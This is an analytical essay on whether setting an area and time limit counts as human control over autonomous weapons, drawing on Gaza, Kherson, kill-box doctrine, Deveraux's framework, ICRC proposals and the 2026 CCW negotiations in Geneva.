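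Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to what became known as the yellow line, which left them holding roughly half of Gaza. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered the army to mark the line and said troops would fire on anyone who tried to cross it. On 17 October, before most of the markers were up, Israeli fire hit a vehicle carrying the Abu Shaaban family in Gaza City. Gaza's civil defence agency said 11 people died, seven of them children. The army said a suspicious vehicle had crossed the line and kept approaching after warning shots, and that troops fired to remove a threat. In late November a drone killed two young brothers near Khan Younis. Their family said they were collecting firewood. The army said it had struck two suspects who crossed the line and approached its troops.

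By the end of that month Gaza's health ministry had counted about 350 people killed since the ceasefire began. The total includes people killed by air strikes far from the line, and nobody has published a reliable figure for those shot by troops for crossing it. In both incidents the army also said that the people were approaching soldiers. A real threat would matter legally, but crossing the line alone would not. It is hard to see how the driver of the family car could have known he was crossing an unmarked line.

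### The "red zones" of Kherson

Kherson is a Ukrainian city on the west bank of the Dnipro, across the river from Russian forces. From mid-2024, Russian drones attacked people there almost daily, dropping grenades on pedestrians and chasing cars, buses and ambulances. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2025 that Telegram channels linked to the Russian military had declared riverside districts "red zones" and warned that any vehicle moving in them was a legitimate target. No official Russian order has become public, so the evidence for what the pilots were told is indirect and consists mainly of those posts and what the pilots then did.

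The UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of which the Russian channels had posted. It concluded in May 2025 that the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city and were crimes against humanity. By October it had counted more than 200 civilian deaths over a wider stretch of the front. Russia denies targeting civilians and did not answer the commission's questions. Russian officials accuse Ukraine of similar drone attacks on the occupied bank, which the commission could not investigate properly because it had no access.

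The drone attacks in Kherson suggest that having a person see the target is not enough to protect civilians. The pilots had live video, often from a few metres away, which gave them a better view than any pilot had over Kosovo. They could see that they were following a man on a bicycle, and they attacked him even though they had enough information to identify him as a civilian.

### How a kill box turns into a free-fire zone

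A kill box can have the same boundaries and hours as a free-fire zone of the kind used in Vietnam, but the two differ in what a crew has to know before it fires. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the crew hold fire inside the boundary. In the river-crossing example, the crew held fire because it couldn't identify eight lorries. It is difficult to find anything in the Netzarim accounts that would have led anyone to hold fire.

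Kill boxes and free-fire zones also differ in whether civilians are told about them. The people living in a kill box normally don't know it exists, so the crew can't infer anything from their presence and has to look at who is there. A free-fire zone depends on publicity. Once an army has dropped leaflets or posted a map, its staff can assume that the civilians have left, and soldiers start to treat anyone still there as an enemy. The unit then counts the dead as enemy too, which makes the assumption look correct. Only an outside check, such as the number of captured weapons or a list of known Hamas members, shows how weak the assumption was.

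The set of permitted targets can grow without anyone redrawing the box. Suppose shells hit the bridge during the night. In the morning the staff drops leaflets over the farmland telling people to stay off the road after noon, and the afternoon's instructions allow crews to treat vehicles on the road as hostile. The quadrant, altitudes and hours have not changed since the day before. But the people with bundles in the back of the lorry are now a permitted target, and they may be on the road because the leaflet told them to leave.

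Pressure also pushes crews to rely on location. Over Kuwait in 1991, crews identified vehicles mainly by where they were, which was often reasonable in a desert full of Iraqi troops. This becomes less reasonable as more civilians enter the area, but it saves just as much time, so a tired crew under fire has a strong incentive to keep doing it.

With an autonomous weapon, somebody decides in writing before launch what it will attack. A profile that matches only howitzers keeps a crude form of identification, and over Kherson it would have spared the man on the bicycle. A profile that matches any moving vehicle applies the red-zone warning through software. In Vietnam, at least two members of Tiger Force tried to stop the killings, and one of them complained to his superiors, but a drone with the wider profile would attack every moving vehicle it found until its time ran out.

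## Does setting the boundary count as human control?

Almost everyone who argues about autonomous weapons accepts that a person should decide where and for how long they may attack. They disagree about whether setting those limits is enough for human control. Some military writers believe it is, because they think people exercise control by planning the attack. Others treat the boundary as one safeguard among several, and a few think it does not address the real problem.

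### Control before launch

Deveraux argues that people are always in control of an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Officials often classify weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, terms that describe what an operator can do after activation. Deveraux thinks this focuses on the last few seconds of a long process. He would define the loop to include everything from design to launch, and accepts that no weapon could then fall outside human control.

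His framework has four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. For certification, people who plan for or operate these weapons would earn a formal qualification, partly through simulated missions, as the US Army's joint fires observers already do.

Deveraux wants policy to state that a trained staff satisfies the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate" human judgement by planning a lawful attack. A division or joint task force might authorise launches of weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could authorise launches of less controversial ones. He advises against reserving the decision for the secretary of war, because commanders would then rarely get to use the weapons.

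As restrictions, the Pentagon could forbid a few uses outright, such as attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and would leave most other limits to a checklist that staffs complete for each mission. For accountability, units would have to report and investigate mistakes, and the Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it has for aviation safety.

In the river-crossing example, the staff would start the checklist by writing down the drone's flight path, the quadrant where it may attack and how long it may go without human contact. They would then narrow the list of targets for this phase of the battle, perhaps to howitzers while the engineers are building the bridge. They would also give a reason in the order for needing an autonomous weapon, such as heavy jamming or a shortage of aircraft.

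Deveraux himself links autonomous weapons to kill boxes. He imagines a headquarters that is planning a coordinated attack but has too few crews and scouts to cover all the ground. It sends them to some areas and autonomous weapons to a few others, where enemy rocket launchers or command posts may be hidden. He calls these areas "kill-box adaptations" and suggests that commanders authorise them through existing procedures.

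Robert Work had already proposed a similar test. In his view, the use of a weapon meets the standard of human judgement if it is part of a sequence of actions tied directly to a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. He thinks humans directly controlling every part of an engagement would be impractical in combat.

Merel Ekelhof, the legal scholar who described the F-16 pilot bombing through cloud, studied how armed forces plan strikes. She argued in 2018 that analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders share control over a strike, so control can't be judged well by looking only at the last person in the chain. Her argument is mainly about where to look for control, and it doesn't show that planning always provides enough of it.

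Two Dutch advisory councils, one on international affairs and one on international law, came closer to saying that setting the boundary counts as human control. In 2015 they told their government that people could keep meaningful control over an autonomous weapon through the "wider loop", in which people decide on the kind of target, the weapon, the time and place, and the acceptable risk to civilians. The councils would accept a weapon that nobody could stop after launch, provided people had made those decisions beforehand.

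These writers are right that planning can matter more than supervision. A commander who keeps a weapon out of a suburb probably protects more people than an operator who has a few seconds to veto a Patriot launch. Deveraux cites the weakness of that veto as support, because if nobody can usefully intervene at the end, the important decisions must come earlier. Bode and Watts conclude from the same weakness that people have lost too much control.

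But Deveraux's definition of control is too broad. If designing and placing a weapon amounts to controlling it, then an army still controls a landmine that a farmer steps on thirty years after the war. Deveraux does treat mines as a precedent, quoting the military writer T. X. Hammes's point that a person chose the mine's location and the weight that sets it off. A definition that counts every weapon as controlled can't help a commander recognise a mission with too little control. The checklist is more useful because staff who fill it in honestly may find that they don't know enough about the area to launch.

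The accountability pillar also has a gap, because a database of mishaps can include only the ones somebody notices. Deveraux expects many strikes in the coordinated attack to go unobserved, and in another of his scenarios people might not know that a strike had happened. If the drone hits a tractor in a remote field and destroys itself, the staff may record only that it didn't come back.

### How a larger zone thins out the judgement

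Article 36, a British disarmament group, helped bring the phrase "meaningful human control" into the international debate. In a 2016 briefing paper, the group's director, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff argued that such control requires the technology to be predictable and reliable, and the user to have accurate information about the weapon and where it will operate. They also thought that a person must be able to act in time and that somebody must answer for the result.

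Moyes and his colleagues emphasise that the law of war applies to each attack separately. If a commander may treat a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, one legal judgement has to cover all of them. The larger the area and the longer the time, the less the commander can know about the circumstances of any one strike.

Suppose the river-crossing staff spends an hour planning. If it sends one drone with one warhead to search a single field for ten minutes, it spends the whole hour on one possible strike in a place it has studied. If it sends ten drones with four bombs each to search the quadrant all afternoon, the same hour covers up to forty strikes, which leaves as little as 90 seconds for each. The staff can't spend any of that time on a particular target, because nobody knows yet what the targets will be.

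A kill box commander also authorises many strikes with one decision, but before each strike a crew looks at the target, however hurriedly, and makes its own judgement.

No maximum zone size follows from Moyes's argument, and probably none could, because the risk also depends on what is in the area.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) looked for a practical way to combine limits. It was a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, and followed a two-day workshop with outside experts.

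Boulanin and colleagues call for three types of control. The first limits the weapon's targets, area, time of operation and effects, and includes ways to switch it off. The second controls the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out while it is active. The third, human–machine interaction, lets a person supervise the weapon and step in. Some of these measures may always be necessary, while the need for others depends on the situation.

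The boundary and hours of a kill box provide the first type of control, and the crew provides the third. The second, control of the environment, is only partial, because the kill box keeps friendly troops out but does nothing to keep civilians out. Anyone who uses the kill box as a model for autonomous weapons is relying on a boundary that planners designed to protect their own side.

The ICRC took part in that study, and its position since 2021 has also gone well beyond limits on area and time. It wants states to limit the situations in which armed forces use autonomous weapons, for example to places without civilians, and to require supervision by a person who can intervene. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks that August, proposes two additions to a draft text. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence,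 proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

Both proposals address dangers that remain however small the zone is. The ICRC worries that weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a smaller box doesn't protect those still inside it. It also fears that police forces or armed groups might acquire weapons designed to hunt people. For weapons that target objects, a shorter time limit reduces the risk of hitting a lorry that soldiers have just returned to its owner, but doesn't eliminate it.

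Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose that the amount of human control required should depend on the weapon and the mission. Their 2019 paper uses five levels of control that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had described. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a particular target before starting the attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that the software suggests. At the third, the software selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the software selects the target and a person has only a short time to veto it. At the lowest level, the software selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

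Amoroso and Tamburrini make the two highest levels the default and propose that states agree on exceptions, such as a ship's last defence against missiles. Under their scheme, tight limits on a weapon's surroundings can justify less supervision but can't replace it entirely. The scheme would rule out sending a drone without a radio link to search the river-crossing quadrant, the sort of mission Deveraux most wants policy to allow.

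### Did anybody choose this target?

The case against counting the boundary as human control applies however rarely the weapon makes mistakes. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that it is wrong to kill a person unless somebody has considered whether to use lethal force in that particular case. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, raised a similar worry in 2013 about letting machines make life-and-death decisions. On this view, a commander who draws a boundary and loads a target profile has given general permission to kill, but nobody has decided to kill the particular person who dies.

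Taken strictly, Asaro's principle would rule out much ordinary warfare. Gunners who shell an occupied trench don't consider each soldier in it. The principle would need to allow for that, perhaps by counting a decision about the trench as a decision about everyone in it. The question is then how large and how mixed a group one decision can cover. It is easier to say that an officer decided to attack everyone in a trench than that they decided to attack everyone who might drive through 550 square kilometres of farmland.

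Limiting the weapon to objects, as Deveraux suggests the Pentagon could do, weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A target profile may match only howitzers, but soldiers drive the trucks that tow them and could be killed in the strike.

A similar question arose on 4 September 2026, the last day of the expert talks in Geneva, when some delegations asked what their draft meant by a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said it meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had themselves determined, such as a formation they had identified, and not a class of targets from which the weapon system picks.

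The chair was explaining which weapons the text covers and didn't say that those weapons lack human control. But the distinction counts against the claim that entering the boundary and the profile amounts to choosing the target, because a staff that enters "howitzers in this quadrant" has chosen a class rather than a particular howitzer.

### The column of trucks without a crew

At 2.35 pm in the river-crossing example, twelve trucks are driving south. The first four are towing howitzers, and people with bundles are sitting in the back of one of the eight behind them. This time the aircraft overhead is a drone with four small bombs and a target profile that matches towed howitzers. Jamming has cut its communications link.

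The boundary works just as well without a crew, because everything the headquarters settled in advance still holds. There are no scouts on the road, the artillery isn't firing through the drone's airspace, and the no-fire circle around the village is in the drone's memory.

The trucks are passing a farmhouse with a car outside when the drone detects the first howitzer. The crew in the original example waited two minutes for the column to reach open fields. The drone attacks at once, unless the staff has told it to keep away from buildings. Suppose the quadrant contains 400 farmhouses and the staff draws a no-fire circle with a 300-metre radius around each. If the circles don't overlap, they cover about 113 square kilometres, or a fifth of the box. The column needs 72 seconds to drive across the middle of one, so the drone would lose little by waiting.

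The staff can therefore move some of the crew's judgement into the boundary while giving up fairly little, but only for things that are on the map. A farmhouse gets the same size of circle whether it is empty or full of people, and a family working in a field gets none.

The drone then ignores the eight lorries. The result is the same as with the crew, and may be more dependable because a drone doesn't get angry or nervous. But a staff that wants to stop ammunition as well as guns has to widen the profile.

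In one of Deveraux's scenarios, loitering munitions watch a main supply route and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel carrier. Eight lorries in a row meet the first condition. The crew held fire because it couldn't tell whether the people with bundles were soldiers or a family, but under Deveraux's rule the number of vehicles would be enough to permit an attack. His scenario is set on a road that the enemy must use for supplies, where most convoys may well be military, but refugees use such roads too, as they did near Djakovica in 1999.

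With a crew overhead, either of the two people in the cockpit could have refused to attack the lorries, and the coordinator or the headquarters could have stopped the attack by radio. With the drone, the last person who could refuse was the officer who launched it, who could refuse only the whole mission. Replacing the crew with a drone removes the only decisions made by people who could see the road, while the headquarters' decisions stay the same.

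A commander may still have good reasons to send the drone. Pilots would have to fly through the enemy's air defences, and a crew dodging missiles may check targets no more carefully than the software does. These are reasons to accept less human control on a particular mission, but setting the boundary doesn't replace the control that is lost.

### Who does what in five cases

The table compares a kill box with weapons that depend more heavily on limits set in advance.

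| | Kill box with a crew | Automatic air defence zone | Missile searching a box | Loitering weapon | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary? | The commander whom the strikes support | Air defence commanders, while the crew enters the system's limits | The crew that fires it, under a commander's orders | The staff or operator, before launch | The unit that lays it |
| Who identifies the target? | The crew | The computer classifies it, and an operator checks if there is time | Nobody. Software compares radar readings with a profile | Nobody. Software compares sensor readings with a profile | Nobody. Weight, contact or a magnetic field sets it off |
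| Who can refuse a particular target? | The crew, the coordinator or a headquarters | An operator, often within seconds | Usually nobody after launch | An operator with a working link, otherwise nobody | Nobody |
| Who notices if circumstances change? | The crew, if it can see well enough | Operators, if they have a correct picture of the airspace | Usually nobody, but the flight may last only a minute | An operator with a link. Otherwise only changes that the software can detect make a difference | Nobody, unless someone is watching the minefield |
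| Who can stop it? | The crew, the coordinator or a headquarters | An operator, who may also be able to abort a missile in flight | Usually nobody | An operator with a link. Otherwise it stops when its time or fuel runs out | A clearance team, or nobody if it has a timer |
| Who answers for an error? | The crew for its judgement, and commanders for their orders | Commanders and operators, though they may blame the design or the training | The crew and the commander who ordered the launch | The commander who approved the mission and whoever set the limits | The commander who ordered it laid, if anyone can still establish who that was |

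The table may make an automatic air defence zone look better supervised than it is. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns showed that an operator's power to refuse an engagement provides little control without the time and information to use it.

No one can intervene once a missile that searches a box has been fired, yet it could be a safer choice than a loitering weapon. If a crew fires at the ground around an enemy column it has just seen, its information is only about a minute old when the missile arrives. With a loitering weapon, hours may pass between the last human judgement and the strike. When the weapon's link is down, no one can refuse a target or notice a change, as with a mine, although it covers far more ground and usually stays active for much less time.

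Mines also provide the longest record of control by boundary alone. Armies have fenced, marked and recorded minefields for generations, but civilians kept dying in them. In 1997 most of the world's states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines rather than rely on better fencing and marking. Several European countries near Russia have since left that treaty, saying they need the mines for defence. Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal under other rules, and the ICRC wants roughly the same distinction between people and objects for autonomous weapons.

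### Shells that nobody watches land

Defenders of autonomous weapons can give a good reply to much of this by pointing to weapons already in use. Artillery crews routinely fire at targets beyond the horizon, and a cruise missile may fly for over an hour before it hits a building. Nobody checks the target just before impact in these cases either, yet few people call the weapons uncontrolled. Deveraux adds the example of homing munitions such as the brilliant antiarmor submunition, which the US Army developed but never fielded. One missile would have released 13 of them over an enemy force, and each would have detected moving vehicles by sound and selected its own target.

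The reply is effective against any rule that a person must watch every impact, but less effective against the demand that a person choose the target. The cruise missile hits a building that somebody studied beforehand. The 13 submunitions would have fallen on a formation that somebody had found, and the chair in Geneva treated that kind of group as determined by people. Artillery crews usually fire at a place where an observer or a drone has just seen the enemy.

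Counter-battery fire is a harder case. A radar tracks an incoming shell and computes where it came from, and gunners may fire back within a few minutes at a gun that nobody on their side has seen. But the shell is strong evidence that the gun was there, and the gunners are firing at that specific gun. If it has driven off and a family has pulled over in the same spot, the family may die. That danger is limited to a small patch of ground for a few minutes, whereas the drone over the river poses it across the whole quadrant for four hours.

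Some practices do involve less judgement about the target than using a drone with a narrow target profile. In Vietnam, American artillery often fired at night at road junctions and suspected camps where nobody had seen an enemy, which the Army called harassment and interdiction. Users of anti-radiation missiles can also be unsure where they will land. On 28 April 1999, a NATO jet fired one at a Yugoslav radar, but it flew on into Bulgaria, which wasn't at war, and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia without killing anyone.

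Armed forces tolerated loose control in these cases, but that isn't a reason to do so again. A searching drone might well make people living near a road junction safer if it replaced unobserved shelling, but they would lose a protection they already had if it replaced a crew that could see the trucks.

### What governments have agreed

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (the GGE on LAWS) had accepted limits of area and time before its latest round of work. The group's 2023 report wasn't binding, but Deveraux notes that it called on states to limit the types of target such weapons can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their operation.

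The group's next task was to draft elements of a possible agreement. The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025) also mentioned limits on the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. Such limits matter most for a drone carrying many bombs, because without them it could repeat a mistake many times.

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph on human control, which by then listed limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. The ICRC also wanted to keep it, but complained that drafters had removed an earlier provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

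The paragraph was still changing in the final days. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair circulated a new draft that morning and moved the passages on human control to informal talks in the evening. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The earlier drafts therefore don't show which limits states finally accepted.

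The chair told the same preparatory meeting that the adopted text requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. The text also gives the closest thing yet to an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, explains that the text covers a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

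Sari points out that this could include a loose network in which one sensor finds the target, another component confirms it and a third attacks, with roles changing as circumstances do. The software that assigns targets to many drones might then count as part of the weapon.

States already read the text differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that human control need not be constant or direct, and that weapons may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised. This is close to the view that setting the boundary is enough. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria said that people must always remain in control of these weapons.

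The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need human involvement suited to the context. It says this could mean supervising the system in real time or controlling it by setting its operational parameters. Area and duration are obvious examples, so for Britain a boundary can sometimes be enough, though the policy doesn't specify when.

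In two public statements in September 2026, British diplomats did not explain when preset limits could replace supervision, and did not call for a treaty. On 3 September they asked for a legally and operationally sound text and praised the new draft as clearer and more concise. At the preparatory meeting they welcomed the adopted report and supported a new mandate for talks within the convention.

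By then, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted more than 70 states that considered the draft elements a good enough basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 states.

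The conference works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over the last two days. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the text contained neither, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open.

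Løvold, who is openly disappointed, thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside this convention. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions were both negotiated that way, though the United States and Russia joined neither.
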